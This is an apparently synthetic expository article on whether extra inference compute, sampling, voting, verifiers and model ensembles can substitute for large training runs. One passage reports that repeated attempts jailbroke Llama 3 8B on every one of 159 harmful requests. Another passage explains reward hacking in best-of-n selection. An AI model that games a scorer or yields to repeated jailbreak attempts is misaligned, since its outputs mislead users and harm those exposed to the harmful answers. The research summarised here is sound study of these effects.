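# Ensembles, routers and extra inference compute as substitutes for large training runs

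## Training compute, inference compute and what counts as a substitute

The quality of a large language model's answers depends on training compute, the computation used to build the model, and inference compute, the computation used to produce each answer. More of either tends to improve the answers. A developer who cannot afford a large training run might therefore hope to compensate by running a weaker model for longer or by running several weaker models together. How well this works matters for law as well as for business, because some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

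### Training and running a model

A model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a program combines with the text it receives. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the program reads a vast body of text and predicts the next token at every point. It makes each prediction with a forward pass through the network, then uses a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change to make the prediction slightly better, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. When training ends, the developer fixes the weights. Inference here means running the finished model, which takes only forward passes. The model reads the question, produces a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

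The unit for both activities is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived two rules of thumb from the structure of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

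training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

and running the model takes

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × (tokens read and written).

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 174.6 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D). Training took about 6ND, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2N, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The training run therefore used about as much compute as generating 900 billion tokens. The parameter count cancels (6ND / 2N = 3D), so training any model takes about as much compute as running the finished model over three times its training text.

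Whether inference uses much compute compared with training depends on how many queries the model answers. GPT-3 uses about a billionth of its training compute to produce a thousand-token answer, so even an answer that used a million times as much would take only a thousandth of the training compute. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once put the company's total output at around 100 billion tokens a day, according to *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, GPT-3 would have used as much compute for inference in nine days as it did for training. A developer can therefore use far more inference compute on a few hard questions, but doing so for every user would be ruinously expensive.

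Both formulas ignore the part of attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones, whose compute depends on the length of the text. For models of GPT-3's generation, this was typically under a tenth of the total. It starts to matter with very long chains of reasoning, because part of the attention compute grows with the square of the output length, as Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney show in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). In mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N means the active parameters only. For many commercial models, outsiders have to guess N and D. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, gives an uncertainty of a factor of three for its confident entries and about thirty for its speculative ones, including GPT-4's.

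A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. That is more than GPT-3 took, even though Qwen3-1.7B has a hundredth of the parameters, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is about 21,000 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule, the usual guide to getting the most from a fixed amount of training compute, recommends about 20.

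*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers do this. It shows how to minimise the total compute a model uses over its lifetime, in training and inference, at a given quality. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to run two trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer to reach that quality reduces total compute by 17%. This approach uses more training compute to reduce inference compute, whereas the substitution argument depends on doing the opposite. For that argument, a model counts as small only if its *training compute* is small, whatever its parameter count.

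### Five ways of spending more at inference

The simplest way to use more inference compute is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering; the compute used rises with every token. A system can also draw many samples, since models usually choose their tokens partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. In best-of-n, a checker or scoring model, called a verifier, ranks the answers and the system returns the highest-ranked one. Voting returns the most frequent answer without a verifier; when the samples come from a single model, researchers call this self-consistency. Routing uses a pool of models and a router that sends each question to one of them. In a cascade, a cheaper model answers first and passes the question to a stronger one when confidence is low. Layering lets models read one another's answers and write new ones, as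 in a mixture-of-agents, where a last model, the synthesiser, writes the final version.

Routing is usually meant to save inference compute, while the other methods multiply it. Layering increases it more than in proportion to the number of model calls. In *PACE*, a framework for fair comparisons between single models and groups of them, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) had five copies of the open model Llama 3.1 8B debate exam questions over three rounds, making fifteen calls per question. A debate used as many tokens as 22 independent answers, because after the first round each copy also had to read what the others had written.

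### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that inference can replace training may mean any of three things.

Calling inference compute a substitute for training compute may mean that one small model, run for longer or sampled many times, matches a larger model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, cite experiments by other groups in which small models matched or beat larger ones through repeated sampling. In their own comparison, a model with N parameters can draw C/(2N) samples with C FLOP for each token position, so ten samples from a 7-billion-parameter model take as much compute as one from a 70-billion-parameter model. They fitted scaling laws to just over a hundred models, all below a billion parameters, and found that when repeated sampling is taken into account, the best use of training compute is to train a much smaller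 model on much more text. They measured coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct and does not include the task of identifying the correct answer.

A claim of substitution may also mean that a pool of small models matches a frontier model (one of the most capable single models of the day), though none of them could do so alone. If true, this removes the need for any single large training run, but it might not reduce total training compute. Ten models each trained with a tenth of a frontier model's compute use as much in total as the frontier model did. Epoch AI's database counts the compute used to pretrain a system's component models towards that system's training compute. Someone who downloads ten models that others have already trained does avoid using that compute themselves.

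The remaining possibility is that a pool of *frontier* models beats each of its members. Such a pool can be useful and worth paying for, but it replaces no training compute, since every member has already had a frontier training run. To demonstrate substitution, someone would have to show that the pool matches a specific model trained with even more compute. That would be the same claim as the one about pools of small models, with the frontier models as the small ones. Results from frontier pools provide little evidence about what a developer could do without access to frontier models, which is usually what people want to know.

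### Four comparisons

Outscoring another system proves very little unless we know what that system was and what resources it had. A claim of substitution has to hold in comparisons with the best single model in the pool, that same model given an equal inference budget, a rival system with the same tools, and the frontier models of the same date.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, provide an unusually clean case. They examined a mixture-of-agents built from six open models, using AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4-based judge compares each answer with one that GPT-4 wrote. The pool won 59.1% of the time, after a correction for length. Its members averaged about 37% on their own, which makes the pool look splendid, but the best of them reached 53.1%, and a user who would otherwise just have picked that model gains six points. Li and colleagues then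 drew six answers from the best member alone and had the same synthesiser merge them. That scored 65.7%. Mixing in the other five models had made things worse. (Six answers on each side is not exactly equal compute, since the models differ in size.)

Many reported gains from multi-agent systems, in which several model instances exchange messages, disappear when a single model gets the same inference budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the tables of nine published studies and found 123 paired comparisons in which the group beat one answer from a single model. In 53 of them, the lead vanished once the single model could also draw several answers, though only 15 of those 53 leads had clearly exceeded noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion is a poor guide to the wider literature. Fourteen pairings of model and benchmark from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues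 illustrate the mechanism. Across them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a five-model debate was right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote over the five answers given before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

That vote used less compute than the debate, which made it a fair baseline for ruling out a gain from debating. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, showing that a group gains something requires a baseline that used at least as much compute, but a baseline that did as well with less is enough to rule the gain out.

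Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. The messages M that agents exchange are a function of the context C, which a single agent could read directly, so M cannot contain more information about the correct answer Y than C does, or I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts in sequence, using four models and five multi-agent designs with equal numbers of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too few for either kind of system to reason usefully.

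The inequality assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, but real models do not, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up where a long or noisy context degrades the single agent. The inequality also limits only the information available, not how much of it a model extracts with a given amount of computation. Every agent in these tests ran on the same model, so the experiment could not have detected the advantage of pooling different models that make different mistakes.

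Differences in tools are easy to overlook when comparing systems. A system that can search the web or execute code will often beat a bare model, and the search engine may account for the entire gain. Differences in information can also distort the comparison. In a synthetic test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each held part of the evidence and reached the right answer through debate 18.2% of the time, using 23,604 tokens. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. One copy with all the evidence scored 92.5% using 777 tokens. Comparing two systems' compute is close to meaningless when the information available to them differs this much.

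Dates distort comparisons because training itself keeps improving. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six every year. Over two years that makes a factor of 4 to 36, before anyone draws a single extra sample. A new small model that matches a two-year-old giant with the help of heavy sampling may owe much of its success to better training, and the sampling will get the credit. Old pools suffer from the same drift in the other direction. By the time Li and colleagues published, a tuned version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters scored 76.7% on AlpacaEval by itself, far above the six-model pool. (That so small a model could top the list also suggests that this benchmark rewards something other than what large training runs buy.)

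### Answers that a machine can check

Some tasks come with a reliable verifier. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and a test suite runs a program to check that it behaves as intended. Extra attempts help small models much more on these tasks. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 63% for p = 0.01 and k = 100. With a proof checker, the whole system succeeds 63% of the time, because the checker discards the failures using very little compute. Without one, the system typically has one right answer among 99 wrong ones, and a vote can find it only if nearly all the wrong answers differ from one another.

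Extra samples help less when checking an answer takes about as much skill as writing it, because it is hard to tell which samples are correct. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say inference methods were slow to catch on for language models partly because, in many early applications, producing a correct answer was not much harder than verifying one. In estimates that Epoch AI reproduces, repeated sampling can substitute for about three orders of magnitude of training compute when answers are easy to verify, and about one when they are hard to verify.

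Even a perfect checker cannot select a right answer if the model never produces one. Once the easier problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more samples, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026). A test suite is also less reliable than a proof checker, because a wrong program can pass every test, and the more programs a system tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one will pass.

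## Drawing many answers from a small model and choosing the best

Repeated sampling helps only if at least one of the sampled answers is right and the system picks it. Small models are surprisingly good at producing a right answer given enough samples, and most of the difficulty is in picking it out.

### Coverage

The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives coverage on a single problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, because k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.02, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so coverage is 87%. With p = 0.001, coverage after a hundred attempts is only about 10%, and reaching 87% takes about 2,000 attempts, because the number needed for a given coverage grows as 1/p.

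Nobody can read p off a model. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of answers, N, and count the correct ones, c. If they then picked k of those N answers at random, the chance of picking no correct one would be C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One minus that ratio, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark, gives pass@k. (Putting c/N in place of p in the simpler formula would, on average, make coverage look lower than it is.)

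In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of open models. Gemma-2B, with two billion parameters, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On competition mathematics, the much smaller Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, but many of these problems have short numerical answers, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The Pythia models, which were trained on little code, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

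On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts per bug from the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt from GPT-4o (29.6% against 24.0%) and cost less ($10.80 against $39 for the whole benchmark).

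However, the 56% measures coverage, meaning that a bug counted as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's grading tests. A programmer facing a new bug does not have those tests. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. They got similar results after removing those problems.

Coverage on a whole benchmark rises much more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averaged over a benchmark, that chance usually follows a power law, roughly a × k⁻ᵇ for constants a and b, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts it by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, traced the difference to a tail of very hard problems.

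If a benchmark's problems had values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), and ten times as many attempts would leave about a tenth of the failures. Real benchmarks often have many more problems with p close to zero. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k. When the density of problems near zero follows pᵇ⁻¹, the average failure rate falls as k⁻ᵇ, so with b = 0.3 a tenfold increase in attempts only halves the failures. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law if and only if the distribution of p has this kind of tail near zero.

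They tested the idea on Pythia models solving 128 mathematics problems, and on attempts to trick frontier models into answering 159 harmful requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, was tricked into answering every request within the sampling budget. It therefore had no tail of hard cases, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law as the number of attempts grew.

This is useful to anyone hoping to replace a large training run with repeated sampling. A modest number of attempts per problem is enough to estimate the distribution of p, and from it the whole curve. In tests on synthetic data, this forecast was as accurate as ordinary curve fitting and used two to four orders of magnitude less inference compute. A developer can learn with relatively little compute that, for example, the last 20% of a benchmark would take a million samples per problem.

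### What a false positive costs

On the problem with p = 0.02, even a verifier that accepts every right answer and only 5% of the wrong ones will accept mostly wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, all 20 right ones pass, but so do 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 20 of the 69 accepted answers, or 29%, are right.

If the system draws 10,000 answers, the verifier accepts 690 and 200 of those are right, which is still 29%. The system finds an answer it accepts after about 14 draws on average, and a larger budget doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier would have to pass no more than about 0.2% of wrong ones. A test suite that is nearly useless for a weak model can still be adequate for a strong one. If the model solved the problem half the time, 95% of the answers accepted by the original verifier would be right.

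Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They used the exercises' original tests, which miss many bugs, as the verifier, and far more thorough tests, written later by other researchers, to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. One such program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this bug because they contained only whole numbers.

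This limits how accurate resampling can make a weak model. If a strong model's single answers are right more often than the weak model's *accepted* answers, the weak model cannot catch up, however many answers it draws. In the study, this was true of several models when compared with GPT-4o.

Shipping a bug usually does some harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they did not count the computation used. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Extra attempts raise the risk of a wrong program passing because the first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks, which leaves the later ones for hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

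How far this carries over to other work depends on the tests. Most of the gap came from a subset of exercises with poor tests, so better tests would make better results possible. But people wrote these tests for a published benchmark, and a system working on new code would often have to write its own.

Verifiers also reject right answers. This matters less than accepting wrong ones, because a system can usually draw another right answer, though doing so takes more inference compute. Brown and colleagues ran known correct programs through the tests for 122 competitive programming problems, and on 35 problems the tests rejected at least one correct program.

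### Scores that reward the wrong answer

Many tasks have no tests to run. For these, developers using best-of-n either score each answer with a reward model, which is a network trained for that purpose, or ask another language model to judge the answers.

A small model can generate correct answers that selection methods fail to pick. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested on competition mathematics, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing among the answers with a reward model, a majority vote and a mixture of the two, but the largest improvement in accuracy over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. They also read 105 solutions with correct final answers to easier, school-level problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, so a better verifier would have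 sound reasoning to detect.

Accuracy can also fall as n grows. Suppose that once in a thousand attempts a model writes a wrong answer that the reward model scores above all others. A single draw returns that answer 0.1% of the time. The coverage formula applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so best-of-100 returns it about 10% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63%. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

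One measure of how hard best-of-n pushes on a score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which tells how far the returned answers differ in distribution from the model's ordinary ones. To calculate it, rank the model's answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹. If no two answers tie, the divergence is

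∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000, with natural logarithms. The shift grows slowly with n, and its size doesn't depend on how good the scores are. But this is an average, and best-of-n can make a particular answer at the top of the ranking up to n times as likely as before.

This factor of n drives the main result of Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the model's ordinary answers. Since selection can make any answer n times as likely, the mean squared error on *selected* answers can be n times as large, and the typical error √n times as large. Leaving out constant factors, they proved that best-of-n falls short of a good reference policy by at most

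R × C × log(R/ε) / n + ε√n,

where R is the highest possible reward and C measures how rarely the model produces the answers that the reference policy would give. The first part shrinks as n grows, because a good answer becomes more likely to appear in the batch. The second part grows, because the batch also contains more answers that the reward model badly overrates.

The best compromise sets n at around ε^(−2/3), which leaves a shortfall of around ε^(2/3). The lowest shortfall that any method could guarantee is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, again leaving out constants, the two shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues also constructed problems on which best-of-n has a shortfall this large, so a better proof could not remove the gap. These problems are worst cases, and the researchers showed that a well-chosen n comes close to the optimum if the model gives every desirable answer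 a reasonable probability.

InferenceTimePessimism, proposed as an alternative to best-of-n, ignores answers that score below a cut-off. Above the cut-off, an answer's chance of being returned rises only in proportion to its score, so one unusually high score cannot dominate the choice. The method's guaranteed performance stays the same however many answers the system draws, although someone still has to tune how cautious it is. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n improved and then declined as the number of answers grew, while InferenceTimePessimism held steady.

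A developer would like to know in advance which way the curve will bend. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both kinds of score follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w for right (correct) and wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. For small n the means decide the contest, and for large n the spreads do. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls towards zero. The top wrong score catches up with the top right one at roughly

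n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the mean scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1 and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1, then n* is about 3,000 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, and about 7 when it is 1.5. A modest change in the reward model's behaviour can therefore determine whether a system benefits from thousands of samples or should stop at a handful. Yano and colleagues estimate n* without knowing which answers are right. They fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers.

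Even if an imperfect scorer almost always picks a right answer once the number of samples n is large enough, the chance of failure falls more slowly than with a perfect verifier. On a single problem, it falls exponentially in n with a perfect verifier, but only roughly as a power of n when scores follow a bell curve. This makes drawing a large number of samples much less attractive than the coverage formula suggests.

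### Small models that beat large ones

A good verifier can still help a small model a great deal. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) solved a simplified case exactly, in which a statistical regression makes k random predictions of a number and a judge favours those closest to its own estimate. If the judge's estimate is close enough to the truth, error falls steadily as k grows. If it is too far off, there is a best value of k, beyond which more predictions increase the error. With a perfect judge and strict selection, error falls as 1/k², because the nearest of k scattered guesses lies about 1/k from the target and the error is the square of that distance. They saw the same patterns when small language models answered school mathematics problems and other models judged the answers. In their theory, the advantage of extra inference compute shrinks as tasks get harder.

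Liu, Gao and colleagues make the boldest claims in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025). They used process reward models, which score each step of a solution, to guide a search that keeps the most promising partial solutions and drops the rest. With this method, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama 3.1 405B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters, scored 71.4% when answering once. On the harder AIME 2024 exam, the small model scored 30.0% and the large one 23.3%.

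The result in the title is weaker. With 512 samples, a one-billion-parameter Llama scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 71.4% for the 405B model. On AIME, which has 30 problems, it scored 10.0% against 23.3%, or three right answers against seven. Drawing more samples helped where the small model was already fairly competent. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which compared a small model with one about 14 times larger, likewise found that extra inference compute was the best substitute for model size on easy questions.

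Liu and colleagues put training compute at 1.62 × 10²³ FLOP for the 3B model and 3.65 × 10²⁵ for the 405B model, a ratio of 225. This comparison seems to leave out the verifier, because their figure for the small model matches the 6ND rule for that model alone. The verifiers they tested had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Scaling up their figure for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that the largest verifier would have taken about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly fifty times as much as the model it was guiding. Together, the small model and this verifier would still have taken less than a quarter of the large model's training compute, but that is a much smaller saving than the ratio of 225 implies.

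The same paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with guided search beat DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, by 83.3% to 79.8% on AIME. But the small model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason from 800,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so someone had to train the large model first. The result is better evidence that a developer can copy a capability with little training than that a developer can do without the large training run that produced it.

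Verifiers also transfer badly from one model to another. With some of the reward models, guided search did worse than a majority vote. The gains also shrank as the answering model improved: Liu and his co-authors reported a relative improvement over a single answer of 155% for the 1B model and under 10% for a 72B model.

Another approach combines many mediocre verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which uses 33 open reward models and judges. Averaging their scores works poorly because some verifiers are much better than others, and finding out which ones normally takes thousands of labelled answers. Weaver turns each score into a yes or no and measures how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If their mistakes are independent, Weaver can estimate each verifier's accuracy from these agreement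 rates, since a verifier that guesses at random agrees with the others no more often than chance. It then discards the worst verifiers and weights the rest by their estimated accuracy. Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions.

With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The first answer averaged 68.4% and a majority vote 72.2%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had extra training in reasoning, averaged 86.7% with one answer. Weaver's lead came from the two general-knowledge benchmarks, and o3-mini stayed slightly ahead in mathematics and graduate-level science. A smaller version, whose answering model and verifiers each had at most about eight billion parameters, reached 70.0%, close to the 70B model's 71.6% with a majority vote in the same comparison. This is probably the most encouraging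 result here for people without access to large models.

Weaver's success depends on a lot of training done by others. The full version uses verifiers with up to 72 billion parameters, and counting component models, as Epoch AI does, would mean adding up the compute from all their training runs. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute, so nobody can calculate the ratio between the two systems. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a right answer will often appear by luck among 100 attempts, and Weaver only has to recognise the correct letter.

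Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes far more computation than writing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance. They report that this cut verification compute by 99.97%, although the totals they list for one science benchmark, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOP per question, work out to a 97% cut. The full set of verifiers is then needed only once for each type of task, to train the small one.

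### Small models that check their own work

Simply asking a small model to judge its own answers does not work well, though it would remove the need for a separate verifier. In the Weaver experiments, a method in which the answering model verified its own 100 answers averaged 66.9%, slightly below the 68.4% for taking the first answer.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes models trained to judge solutions as well as write them. At inference, such a model writes several solutions and checks each one, and the system combines these verdicts with a majority vote. This consistently beat voting alone on mathematics problems. Learning to verify requires some additional training, but far less than a larger model would.

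Judging answers side by side also seems to help. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) tests a verifier that evaluates up to 64 candidate answers together, rather than one at a time as verifiers usually do. On models with between one and eight billion parameters, it picked the right answer more often than the best conventional verifier. It also roughly halved the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability that an answer is right and the actual outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Any such method can only pick a right answer if the model produces one. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 1B on easier problems than two of the other models because it got almost nothing right on AIME.

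Size is an unreliable guide to how well a model judges itself. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its own answers better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but a reasoning model of similar size from another family was less reliable. The paper compared only a few models, so a developer would have to test each candidate separately.

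In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues ran a broader test of whether cheap models with extra inference compute can match a strong recent model. They ran five cheap models on 350 tasks and compared them with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's stronger models. Each cheap model could use up to four times its normal output budget, and the researchers counted every call toward that limit, including those that judged answers.

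| Type of task | Best cheap model, one attempt | Best cheap model, extra compute | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (60) | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| Office-style workflows in apps (160) | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Work in a computer terminal (30) | 3 | 3 | 13 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the cheap models throughout. It solved 99 programming problems at the first attempt, so its win there did not depend on sampling, and Opus also reached 99 once the researchers installed a software library that its programs had needed. In mathematics, extra compute closed roughly half of the gap with Opus. The improved DeepSeek result cost $0.176 per problem at the provider's peak prices, against $0.103 for Opus, but slightly less than Opus at off-peak rates. DeepSeek was limited to four times the compute of a single answer, while the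 earlier studies drew hundreds of samples, so larger batches might do better on the mathematics.

The programming results also show how much the selection method matters. Yang and colleagues collected three programs per problem from each of the five models, and 457 of the 500 batches contained at least one correct program. When the model itself read the three programs and picked one, it submitted a correct program 376 times. In 61 batches it failed to return a usable choice even though the first available program was correct. Running the programs on the few worked examples in the problem statement and keeping the one that passed the most produced a correct submission 453 times. This method was also 12–49% cheaper, because it needed no further call to a model.

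### Where checking is cheap

Choosing the best of many answers is most reliable in formal mathematics. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed twenty papers on verification and classed only proof checkers, such as the one built into the language Lean, as free of false positives. Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, because a valid proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't solve the original problem.

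Programming is the next most suitable area for repeated sampling, provided that good tests exist before sampling starts. Competitive programming problems come with worked examples, and mature software projects have large test suites, although a new feature usually has no tests yet. Incorrect programs can still pass the tests, and this risk is greatest for small models because they need the most attempts.

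A benchmark can automatically mark numerical answers to math problems because it has the answer key. A user with a new problem has no key, so the system has to rely on votes, reward models or judges to choose an answer. The same is true of science questions, legal analysis and most factual questions. Creative writing may have no single right answer.

Tasks that act on the world are harder still, because a system cannot always discard a bad attempt and try again. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, every later attempt starts from a changed situation. In the app workflows that Yang and his co-authors tested, the cheap models could only draft several plans and pick one before acting. On average this lowered their success rate, often because a model failed to produce a usable plan or choice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 workflows, but only 55 when it reviewed its own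 progress after every two steps.

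## Majority voting and the limit set by shared errors

When a task has no verifier, the simplest way to choose among several answers is to return the most frequent one. Counting votes takes almost no compute, and a group of voters can be right far more often than any of its members. How well this works depends on whether the voters make the same mistakes.

### Independent voters

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out the basic case in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his result. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the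 group grows.

With eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when at least six of them are. The probability of this is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ,

which comes to about 75%. With 101 such voters it is about 98%. If p is below one half, extra voters do harm. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 25% of the time.

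Voters who never communicate may still not be independent. Two jurors can believe the same lying witness, and two language models can learn the same misconception from the same web pages. Grouping cases by what misleads people may well make the remaining errors independent, but it doesn't make the theorem apply. In cases with a convincing liar, most jurors will be wrong, so a larger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and rejects the idea that huge groups become infallible.

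### Voting over one model's samples

Samples that one model draws for the same question are independent, because the model generates each one without seeing the others, but voting can still fail if the model isn't competent on that question. A vote over many samples returns the answer the model is most likely to give, even if it is wrong. Chen, Davis and colleagues proved this with the law of large numbers in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024). That answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of samples, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number.

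Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scatters its remaining answers. A vote over 100 samples is right about 11% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 is right less than 0.01% of the time. Coverage is practically 100% after a few dozen samples, so a good verifier would solve the question easily. Voting would also solve it if the wrong answers were more varied. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, a vote over 100 samples would be right more than 99% of the time, even though each sample would still be right only 30% of the time.

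Self-consistency relies on wrong answers being scattered in this way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning many times and took the most common final answer. They expected sound reasoning to reach the same answer by different routes more often than faulty reasoning would. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to its own text did not help.

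These results were discouraging for anyone hoping to replace a large model with a small one. The 20-billion-parameter model UL2's score rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems, and larger models generally gained more from voting.

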